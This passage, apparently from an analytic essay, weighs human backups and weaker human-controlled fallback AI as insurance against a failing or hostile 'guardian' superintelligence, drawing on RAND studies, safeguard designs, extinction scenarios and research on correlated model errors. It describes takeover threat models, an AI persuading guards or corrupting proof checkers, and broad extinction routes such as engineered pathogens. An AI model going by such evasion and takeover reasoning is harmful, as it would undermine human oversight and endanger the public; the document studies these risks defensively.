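Kokotajlo replied that the public does not want OpenAI to gain enormous unaccountable power, and that outside experts could list the reforms that would prevent it. OpenAI would probably not have started any of their top ten, he argued, yet this would not convince enough people that the company was acting in bad faith. In the same way, some employees might conclude that their AI was hostile but fail to persuade the rest. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, objected that an AI company has far more influence over its own AI than a few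 campaigners have over OpenAI. He expected a substantial effect if everyone at the company wanted the defences and used Davidson's test. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different and said he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI.

Much therefore depends on whether people distrust the system when they order their defences, and they probably would not distrust a guardian AI with a good record. The practical answer is to build the defences before the guardian exists. A mask factory that is already open by then cannot contain a flaw that the guardian designed, although the guardian could later take over its management or offer it "improved" machinery.

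Rival AIs could also do the building, but Kokotajlo expects that any trustworthy ones would be too far behind. He fears that a six-month lag would be fatal, while Davidson thinks it would matter little because installing equipment across the world takes years. Others share Carlsmith's worries about rival AIs. The AI researcher Abram Demski thinks they might have the same faults, and Finnveden fears that they would join forces. Davidson is more hopeful, because a single AI that sided with humans could expose the others. Finnveden likes the idea of offering AIs deals to do this but doubts that people would credibly promise enough to tempt them.

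Kokotajlo also argues that surviving would not be enough to win. He agrees that good defences could prevent a single decisive strike, but says that even if France's power grid resisted every hack, the country would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from factories in both the United States and China. This is a serious objection to any hope of victory, but Buterin claimed only that a clean victory for the AI could be made unlikely. Kokotajlo largely concedes this, saying that real events would probably be messier than his scenario.

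### Barriers that do not depend on outwitting the attacker

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at RAND, look for defences that would hold even against an attacker cleverer than the people who built them. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they propose treating a superintelligence as security engineers treat any other attacker, by stating what it can do and then combining basic building blocks into rules that people can follow. The blocks would come from limits on computation (some calculations take too long), on information (nobody can deduce a fact from data that contain no trace of it) and on moving things in the physical world.

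In their example, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan gains greater powers, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add more protection.

They first move their encryption keys off any networked computer, so that AIvan cannot find them by searching files. They then add Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals from electronic equipment. Next they adopt post-quantum encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that even a quantum computer should not be able to solve in a useful time. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a secret key of truly random symbols that is as long as the message and used only once.

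The pad works even by hand. Suppose Alice wants to send HOLD. She and Bob already share the random numbers 10, 3, 20 and 5. She moves each letter that many places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z, and gets RRFI. Bob subtracts the same numbers to recover HOLD. AIvan sees only RRFI. If the numbers had been 12, 6, 1 and 4, the original message would have been FLEE, and every other four-letter word also has a set of numbers that turns it into RRFI. All 456,976 possible sets (26⁴) are equally likely, so AIvan can learn nothing from RRFI about which word Alice sent, even with more computing power.

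This guarantee is real but limited. Alice has to get the numbers to Bob safely beforehand, and they must never reuse them, because comparing two messages encrypted with the same numbers can reveal both. AIvan can still see that they are communicating, jam the signal, steal the numbers or trick Bob into reading the message aloud. In a world run by a guardian AI, the guardian might have made the device that generated the numbers.

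Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat persuasion as a way round the protocol, but argue that it is never certain to work and that each attempt risks exposure. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action, or dividing a secret so that no single person holds all of it. If an AI had a 50 per cent chance of persuading each of five guards, and the guards decided independently, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of persuading them all (0.5⁵). The estimate depends on that independence, and a convincing false report of an emergency could persuade all five at once, especially if it came from their guardian.

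Human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards on the RAND list. The Stuxnet computer worm reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. A person can carry data out of a shielded room, a slow connection is still fast enough for a short message, and thieves often get past encryption by fooling whoever holds the password. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would answer that the safeguards are layers meant to slow an attacker and make detection more likely, not a perfect barrier. Stuxnet is also a problem for that answer, because it had damaged centrifuges before anyone outside the operation identified it.

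Scale is a further difficulty, because protecting one message between two people is much easier than protecting every weapon, waterworks, power station and self-driving car that an AI might turn against the public. Engineers would need years to secure them all and would have to keep checking their work. Encryption also would not stop an attacker with a weapon that nobody had imagined. But if the safeguards held, they would also work against terrorists, hostile governments and anyone who stole a powerful AI, so the money spent on them could still be worthwhile even if the feared AI attack never happened.

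*Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes another RAND exercise, a simulated cyberattack, in which participants reached a similar view about timing. Many judged existing capabilities insufficient. They thought that if a rogue AI really were behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI would already have spread so widely. Their priorities were faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan, all in place before the crisis.

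### How firm the limits are

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that the limits of computing make containment impossible in principle. They build on Alan Turing's halting problem, which shows that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Someone could write a program that runs a second program and harms people only if the second one stops. A method that could always determine whether the first program was harmful would also determine whether the second one stops, so no such method can exist.

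This rules out a perfect judge of all possible programs, but not a locked room or a one-time pad, because neither depends on predicting what the AI will do. Engineers can also restrict themselves to simple programs whose behaviour they can prove. The result is a problem for anyone hoping to certify a guardian AI as safe by inspecting its code, but it matters much less for Alice and Bob.

Many of the limits on computation are unproved assumptions, so they are less secure than the word "limit" suggests. HAWK, a post-quantum method for signing messages, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours of work. Anthropic put the cost at roughly $100,000. The attack cut the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break,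 and nobody had yet put HAWK into use.

In October, Fortnow and Gasarch reported in *Computational Complexity* that OpenAI had disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption in computer science about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) writes in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that Anthropic announced an algorithm in late November that could in theory solve some of the puzzles behind post-quantum encryption, but sees no immediate threat. The US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to stronger encryption. Government agencies said in a joint statement, quoted in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026), that recent advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

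These results weaken one of Alice and Bob's protections but not others. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) explains why. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an open line, needs rare, highly structured mathematical problems, and a clever attacker may find a way to exploit that structure. Ordinary ciphers, where both sides already share a key, can use almost any thorough method of scrambling, and it would be very surprising if every such method had a shortcut for breaking it. The one-time pad is safer still because its security has been proven.

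People who wanted to communicate without a guardian would therefore do well to exchange keys in person while they still could. Waiting to replace an encryption method until it was broken would be risky, because new encryption has historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use, according to an AI Frontiers article. The article also suggests splitting the job of handing out keys among several providers in different countries, for example five, so that three would have to cooperate to reconstruct a key. The split would not help if a single guardian ran all five.

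### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who also co-wrote the safeguards paper, describes an earlier RAND study of how hard it would be to cause human extinction. Together with an engineer and a mathematician, he started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They assumed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked only whether it could.

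The team judged nuclear war the least likely method. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. Burning the most fuel-rich areas would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Pathogens were more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to infect or kill in some other way.

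Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. People make a greater weight of plastic each year, though an AI would have to hide its production of the gases from international monitors.

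The RAND team found that human extinction would be very hard to achieve, but did not show that it was impossible. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the full report found that AI is currently unlikely to cause extinction alone. The most useful finding for human fallback capacity is that isolated communities might keep a pandemic from killing everyone.

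The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, rejects the study's approach in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that humans had thought of. It also argues that an AI would take control first and could kill everyone later, if it wanted to. Germany gained control of the Netherlands in 1940 when the country of 9 million surrendered after bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants.

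That ratio understates how hard conquest was, because a German army had already invaded. The Dutch could also expect most of their people to survive surrender, whereas people facing an AI known to want extinction could not. A reader defended RAND by arguing that it had deliberately studied only ways of killing everyone. That is fair to the researchers, but it means the study does not address how hard it would be to cause a permanent loss of control.

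Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the means to keep going without humans. A guardian AI that was already in control and had a robot workforce might have all of these except the goal. If its power stations and chip factories still needed human crews, killing everyone would soon shut it down too. But as the Observatory points out, an AI in control could spend decades having people build the machines that would replace them.

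## The case for human capacity as insurance against the other failures

Even if no human backup could beat a hostile guardian AI, one could still help a great deal if the guardian broke down or slowly decayed instead. Similarly, home insurance usually excludes war damage, but people buy it because it covers fire. Someone can therefore accept the sceptics' whole argument about superhuman strategy and still want a backup.

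### What a backup would be worth

Suppose the guardian has failed. The value of a backup is the improvement it makes to humanity's chances in each type of failure, weighted by how likely that type is:

value = Σ P(type) × (survival chance with backup − survival chance without)

Σ means the sum over every type of failure. Survival here means avoiding an existential catastrophe, so permanent powerlessness counts as not surviving even if nobody dies. One type of failure can turn into another, so each course of events is classified by the failure it began with, and its chance of survival accounts for whatever happens later.

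All the numbers in this example are invented. The example divides outages into two kinds, because an outage is much more dangerous if someone has already made an engineered pathogen or a similar weapon.

| Type of failure | Chance, given a failure | Survival without backup | Survival with backup | Gain in points | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile failure | 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
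| Outage, engineered threat active | 15% | 60% | 70% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Quiet outage | 25% | 94% | 96% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Slow failure | 10% | 50% | 70% | 20 | 2.0 |
| All failures | 100% | 40% | 44.25% | | 4.25 |

The backup raises humanity's overall chance of survival by 4.25 percentage points. Hostile failures make up half of all failures but account for only 0.25 points of that gain. Slow failures are the rarest type but account for nearly half of the gain, because people who notice them have years to act.

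A sceptic might answer that a superintelligence that fails will almost always turn hostile. If 90 per cent of failures are hostile, and the other three kinds shrink in proportion to 3, 5 and 2 per cent, the gain from the backup is 1.25 percentage points, less than a third of the earlier figure. The backup therefore still has some value even if most failures are hostile and people would nearly always lose to a hostile guardian. Anyone deciding how much to spend on it has to estimate these weights, which nobody can measure because no guardian exists.

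The half point for hostile failure covers things like deterrence and the survival of isolated groups. A sceptic who sets it to zero reduces the total to 4 points in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

Even a small increase in the chance of survival would save many lives on average. If failing to survive meant the death of all eight billion people, a gain of 1.25 percentage points would save an average of 100 million lives. That figure assumes the guardian has failed. If the guardian had only a 20 per cent chance of ever failing, the backup would save an average of 20 million.

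No single part of a backup helps with every failure. A food store is useful in an outage, while a team of independent inspectors might catch a guardian's goals drifting. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which parts of the world could best withstand global catastrophes, similarly found nowhere resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but it would still depend on international trade and cooperation.

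Planners who are unsure of the weights therefore have a reason to start with whatever helps in several rows of the table. *Extinction of the human species* argues similarly that a civilization that handles foreseeable catastrophes well will have resources, foresight and habits of coordination that also help against threats it did not foresee.

### Whether the money would do more in prevention

One objection is that the money would be better spent on preventing the guardian from failing. If the guardian has a 20 per cent chance of failure and there is no backup, the chance that it fails and existential catastrophe follows is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 per cent. With the backup, it is 0.20 × 0.5575, or 11.15 per cent. Engineers could achieve the same result without a backup by reducing the guardian's chance of failure from 20 to about 18.6 per cent. If most failures would be hostile, a reduction to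 19.7 per cent would be enough. In principle, the money should go to whichever improvement costs less.

Nobody knows the costs, but there is a published dispute about how to divide money between prevention, response and resilience in general. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour spreading a large budget across all three layers. With a small budget, they say it may be best to fund only one layer, because the money can run out before the cheap improvements there do. They also warn against spending on a layer that is almost certain to fail. For example, once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, there is probably no way to keep the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. This reasoning supports the sceptics on one point. If human resistance to a hostile guardian is nearly hopeless, money for resistance would be better spent on keeping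 the guardian from turning hostile.

Critics of the even spread argue that spending should follow expected harm, which is a catastrophe's probability multiplied by its severity. If catastrophes that kill ten times as many people are a hundred times rarer, they cause only a tenth as many deaths on average. Prevention should then get the most money and resilience the least, since resilience matters only in the rarest and worst cases.

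This argument's weakness is that it extends a pattern from past disasters to ones that might work quite differently. We can't learn from past wars how likely an engineered pathogen is to kill everyone. The two sides are also partly measuring different things, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues aimed only to reduce the chance of extinction. Prevention also stops smaller disasters that kill thousands or millions, so people who care about those too have good reason to give it a larger share.

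By contrast, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommends efforts to limit the damage after the first weapon has gone off in a nuclear war, such as ways to control escalation and end the war. It makes this recommendation in *Philanthropy to the right of boom* and related work, and argues that donors who are unsure what works should favour neglected strategies. Critics reply that low past spending exaggerates the neglect, because spending would rise sharply once a war looked likely.

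That reply is weaker for a guardian AI. Money that arrives after a sudden outage cannot train a generation of engineers or build a vaccine factory within weeks, particularly if the guardian had been running the banks and building sites. The reply partly holds for slow failure, because people who noticed the decline might have years to spend the money.

Figures for ordinary disasters can also mislead. The United Nations Development Programme says in *The resilience revolution* that a dollar of prevention saves up to $15 of recovery. But early warning, one of its main examples, can reduce losses by 30 per cent and does not prevent storms. The comparison is between preparing beforehand and paying later, and a human backup is a form of preparation.

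I can only guess at the right balance between spending on a guardian's safety and spending on a human backup. But builders would already be spending enormous sums on making the guardian safe, so another million dollars there would probably achieve less than the first million spent on a backup. This argument weakens as the backup grows, and any particular backup might still not work.

### Whether human capability is itself the danger

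People wanted a guardian partly because small groups of humans can do enormous harm, but a backup deliberately leaves humans with skills, laboratories and powerful equipment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish malicious risks, where a small group wants to cause widespread damage, from accident risks, such as an engineered pathogen escaping from a laboratory despite its precautions. A laboratory kept as a backup could create either kind of risk.

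Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Bostrom thought that more than one person in a million might be willing to destroy civilization. If the rate were exactly one in a million, a backup organisation with 100,000 randomly chosen staff would have about a 10 per cent chance of employing at least one such person. Screening would lower that chance, and staff turnover would raise it.

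Adding protectors can reduce protection. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the danger, partly because any new guard could turn out to be an insider threat.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested the idea with a computer simulation. The simulated sites need ten guards but start with eight, and their managers hire more whenever security seems too low. When the extra guards have no side effects, security rises to the desired level. In another run, the managers can properly supervise only ten guards, and infiltration becomes more likely beyond that number. Security rises for a while but falls back before reaching its target, so the managers hire even more guards, which makes the problem worse.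 Ghaffarzadegan proposes expanding supervision along with the guard force.

The simulation runs on assumed equations, so it shows that this kind of backfire is possible but not that it is common. Ghaffarzadegan also notes that another researcher, Yellman, thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy.

The objection applies much more to some parts of a backup than to others. Food stores, hand pumps, masks and radios are of little use to someone who wants to end civilization. Laboratories that can develop a new vaccine are much more dangerous, because their staff could use many of the same skills to make a pathogen. Yet these laboratories may also be what people need most if an engineered threat arises during an outage.

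The invented numbers show roughly how safe the laboratories would have to be. Suppose they supply all of the 1.5 points in that row of the table, but sometimes cause a threat that turns a quiet outage into a dangerous one. With the backup, humanity has a 96 per cent chance of surviving a quiet outage and a 70 per cent chance of surviving a dangerous one. The laboratories do more harm than good once they raise the share of dangerous outages from 15 to about 21 per cent of all failures. That margin is narrow, and a single badly run laboratory might exceed it.

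While the guardian works, it could inspect the laboratories. But a guardian that knows everything about the backup could destroy it after turning hostile. A compromise would let the guardian inspect only the dangerous parts of the backup. If the guardian then turned hostile, people would lose their laboratories, which probably would not have saved them in that case, but they might keep their food and radios.

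### Whether a backup would make people careless

A backup might also make people less careful to avoid a failure, because they believe it would not matter much. The formula above leaves this out, because it assumes the guardian has already failed. In the example, the backup reduces the overall chance of catastrophe from 12 to 11.15 per cent. If it also made the builders careless enough to raise the guardian's chance of failure from 20 to just over 21.5 per cent, the whole benefit would disappear. If 90 per cent of failures were hostile, the backup would help less, and a rise to 20.3 per cent would be enough to cancel the benefit.

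Sagan called this problem overcompensation. The design researcher Don Norman gives everyday examples in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). He says that drivers with seat belts go faster, and that people push a machine past its first safety limit because "the backup will catch any problem". He offers no measurements, and driving slightly faster doesn't necessarily cancel a seat belt's protection.

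Extra checks can also lead each checker to do less, which Sagan called shirking. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects the number of reviewers was part of the reason nobody noticed. The guardian's inspectors might relax in the same way if they knew a backup team was ready.

In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, neither shirking nor overcompensation lowers security by itself. Shirking is mainly wasteful. Ten guards would be enough if hiring stopped there, but the managers are slow to notice that security has improved and hire more. Each guard then does less, and on the assumed figures the site ends up with about 17 guards doing the work of ten. Overcompensation causes trouble more slowly, because managers who feel secure take on new risky projects until they are close to the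 limit again, and eventually even weak attackers become dangerous.

False confidence is worst when the backup does not work. Norman describes a DC-10 airliner that had several hydraulic lines so that it could lose one and still fly. All of them ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident there destroyed them together. A human-run power grid would have the same flaw if it relied on the guardian for timing signals and nobody had noticed.

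Regular tests could expose such flaws, for example by having one region manage without the guardian for a day. People would also see how weak their backup was, which should help curb overconfidence. But Norman warns that the most dedicated workers defeat safety measures that get in the way of their jobs, as when they prop open a locked door with a waste basket. Nurses with patients to treat might likewise reconnect to the guardian halfway through the test.

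### Whether postponing a failure makes it worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make the more radical argument that some safety measures are worse than useless. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher. A fall that would have broken a few bones may then kill her, so it would be kinder to refuse.

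The argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen. The paper suggests counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect an AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that an AI can be expected to have at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

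Together these premises imply that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very implausible, and ask which premise to give up. They do not extend the argument to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for instance, does not help scalpels become more dangerous.

A human backup is closer to what Cappelen and colleagues call mitigation, such as a net under the climber, than to chalk. It challenges the second premise, because a longer fall need not be worse if a net catches the climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI is about to spread, but they doubt that it could cope with a final AI catastrophe. Mitigation depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability. Repairing damage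 also takes much finer control than causing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a rock, but smoothing them out is extremely hard. Even if defences kept pace with the danger on average, they would sometimes fall behind, and a single lapse could be enough to allow a catastrophe.

These are good reasons to doubt that people could undo the damage, but insurance against extinction requires much less. A backup that let a billion people die but left the rest able to recover would fail terribly by the 10,000-death standard, yet it would still prevent an existential catastrophe.

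Cappelen and colleagues also worry that mitigation might delay a failure, or make very early and very late failures both more likely. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the guardian's years in service, so a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is instead equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the average damage rises to (25 + 225) / 2 = 125. A backup could delay failure by covering for a guardian's early mistakes so well that people kept a system they should have abandoned.

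Taken as a whole, the argument counts more against the guardian than against the backup. A guardian prevents lesser disasters while its own power grows, just as chalk prevents small slips while a climber gets higher. The more people have come to depend on the guardian, the worse an outage will be. If it stops after one year, many engineers will remember how to run the power grid without it, but after fifty years perhaps none will. A backup that keeps people in practice limits this dependence.

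The argument does count against a backup if having one leads people to build the guardian sooner or give it more power than they otherwise would. Setting a limit on the guardian's powers before anyone knows how good the backup will be would help prevent this.

Cappelen and colleagues make an exception for measures that both prevent falls and soften them. They compare these to handles fixed to the mountain, which make the climb safer and give a falling climber something to grab. Human experts who check the guardian's work and can also take it over would serve both purposes.

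The first premise is the easiest to reject. If a guardian has an 80 per cent chance of never failing, as in the example above, a measure that seems only to postpone failure may prevent it. Readers objected that the paper by Cappelen and colleagues assumes its conclusion and overlooks the option of halting AI development. The second objection is only partly fair, since the paper mentions a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one possible consequence of its argument.

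In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that the more widely an economy uses AI, the harder it is to get rid of. They also suggest that people should use any AI accident to win support for a ban on further development, though they do not support causing one. A human backup would make a ban much more practical after a guardian's first serious mistake. People who could keep their hospitals and waterworks running without the guardian could leave it switched off while they decided what to do. Otherwise, they might have to restart it before fixing the fault.

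## The case for weaker AI under human control as a fallback

People who had switched off a faulty guardian would manage better with some AI than with none. A fallback AI is a separate, less capable system that answers to humans and takes over part of the guardian's work when the guardian fails. It might search sewage samples for unfamiliar viruses, design vaccines, find flaws in the software that runs power stations, or work out which trucks should carry insulin to which towns. (RAND researchers have also considered a "tool AI" for hunting a rogue AI, which is a more dangerous job.)

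Such a system is worth having if it does these jobs well enough and does not fail along with the guardian. Avoiding a joint failure is harder than it looks, because systems built separately by different people often have the same faults.

### What the fallback could be

Vitalik Buterin recommends that people defend themselves against persuasion with loyal AI running on their own devices. His example in *My response to AI 2027* is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Similar tools could check web links, payment addresses and rumours. A person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI would then have help from an analyser only slightly less capable than the persuader. In an outage, local AI would keep working as long as the device had power, though a phone can hold only a small model.

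Buterin also defends open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He argues that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so opposing open models has become riskier. But he does not support speeding up the most advanced AI just because the result would be open. In late 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the strongest public models. The leading companies have even better models that they have not released. A guardian that had improved itself or held back its rivals could be much further ahead of open models than these companies are.

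Once thousands of people hold copies of a model, neither a guardian nor a government can easily withdraw it. Some of them may want to use it to make a pathogen, and an AI that is perfectly loyal to its user would help them. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* points out that users have already stripped the safeguards from many open models. If a society built a guardian because it feared such people, it would probably want only hospitals, health agencies and a few governments to hold the fallback.

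The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, which has no goals of its own (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The researchers want it to help human scientists, block dangerous actions by other AIs, and assist research on building smarter AI safely. As a fallback, it could estimate how dangerous an unfamiliar virus was, or which of twenty vaccine designs was most likely to work. People or ordinary software would then have to act on the answer.

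Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training would rarely produce a dangerous system of this kind. The training data would separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the AI learned to explain what people say and not to imitate them, drives and all. Training would also never reward the AI for what happened after it gave an answer. To cause serious harm, it would have to give many wrong answers that fitted together, for example by repeatedly assuring people that the steps of a deadly plan were harmless. Few possible predictors would do this by chance, and nothing in the training would push towards them. The paper puts this as a limit:

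chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors that fit the training objective about equally well. C is the factor by which training might accidentally increase that share. As an invented example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper gives reasons to expect both quantities to be small but does not measure them.

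The argument has gaps that matter for a fallback. Nobody has a finished method for sorting the training data into claims and facts. The result applies to one predictor, not several working together, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as an AI sincerely judging a lethal virus harmless. The argument also depends on no adversary having chosen the training data. People couldn't count on that if a guardian managed most of the world's information, so they would do better to collect the data before the guardian existed.

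LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the non-profit that Bengio helps to lead, describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Critics also say Scientist AI may come too late, because the most advanced AI is improving quickly and is expensive to match. That would be a serious problem for a system meant to police the strongest AIs, but less so for a fallback, which does not have to match them.

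### Why a weaker system might be enough

An outage of the superintelligent defender leaves no superior opponent, so an AI as good as a strong team of virologists would be very useful, even if the defender could have done the same work in an afternoon.

A weaker system can also check many answers that it could not have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Similarly, a laboratory can test whether an antibody sticks to a virus without knowing how to design the antibody. A fallback could help people check designs that the guardian left behind, or notice during a slow failure that the guardian's list of dangerous DNA sequences was out of date.

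A reliable way to check answers can matter more than having many AIs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of its models answered correctly. But a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because the vote missed correct answers that some models had given. Instead of voting, people with a working laboratory could test several proposed vaccines and keep the one that worked.

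However, some things are hard to check. For example, a rare side effect may appear only after a million people have had the vaccine. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter in the exchange with Buterin, argues that a hostile superintelligence could corrupt even tools that come with mathematical proofs by exploiting bugs in the proof-checking software or predictable human misunderstandings. If the guardian failed because of an ordinary outage, its old designs might contain mistakes but probably not deliberate sabotage.

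In a hostile failure, the best argument for weaker AI is that defenders may control the physical sites. An AI working with the crew of a pumping station can have someone close a valve by hand, while a much cleverer attacker has to get a machine or a bribed worker inside. This helps less against a former guardian, which might already have robots in the building.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote, on the assumption that two teams would rarely make the same mistake. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss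 it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

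About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when numbers are rounded. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Students from both universities made the same mistakes, apparently because parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless, and they warned that other programs might behave differently.

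In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many had the same geometry error. They needed the smallest circle containing three points but calculated the circle through all three, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in line.

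Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one terrible program caused more than half of the individual failures, and voting is very good at overruling a single bad member. Voting did little about the shared mistakes, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar pattern across twelve models and 224 problems. Mixed models failed together less often, but still far more often than chance would predict.

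### What a shared fault does to the odds

These shared mistakes are common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain the most widely used way to allow for them, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Let p be the chance that a system fails when people need it, and let b (beta) be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause that disables both systems. Then

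P(both fail) = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

If p is 5 per cent and b is 10 per cent, the chance of a shared failure is 0.5 per cent and the chance that two separate failures coincide is about 0.2 per cent, which gives a total of about 0.7 per cent. If the systems were independent, the chance that both fail would be 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. Once the guardian has failed, the fallback therefore has about a 14 per cent chance of failing too, instead of 5 per cent.

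Adding more fallbacks soon stops helping. A third system lowers the chance that all of them fail to about 0.5 per cent, but a hundred more would barely lower it further, because the shared cause disables them all. Cutting b from 10 to 2 per cent with only two systems would do better, at about 0.34 per cent. Similarly, giving a thousand hospitals copies of one open-weight model protects against losing the model but not against a flaw that every copy shares.

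The model simplifies crudely by assuming that both systems are equally likely to fail and that a shared cause always disables everything. One industrial standard gives values of b between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves, and an older checklist goes up to 30 per cent for the worst designs. With b at 30 per cent, the chance of both failing would be about 1.6 per cent. Nobody knows the right value of b for a guardian AI and its fallback.

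The value of b also depends on the type of failure. In an outage, a power cut or a bug in shared software might disable both systems. A hostile guardian would try to disable the fallback, which could push b close to 100 per cent however different the two systems were.

### How alike today's AI models are

Evidence from current models suggests that b could be high even in an outage. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

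AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3, so a second human opinion may be worth more than a second AI's.

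Being weaker may make a fallback more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AIs that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The leading models were more accurate on that test, so choosing an older or simpler fallback may mean accepting a higher p to get a lower b.

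Comparing systems two at a time can still miss how often they all fail together. Suppose three systems each fail on half of all days. If their failures are independent, all three fail on one day in eight. But suppose the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both work. Any two are still independent, yet all three now fail on one day in four.

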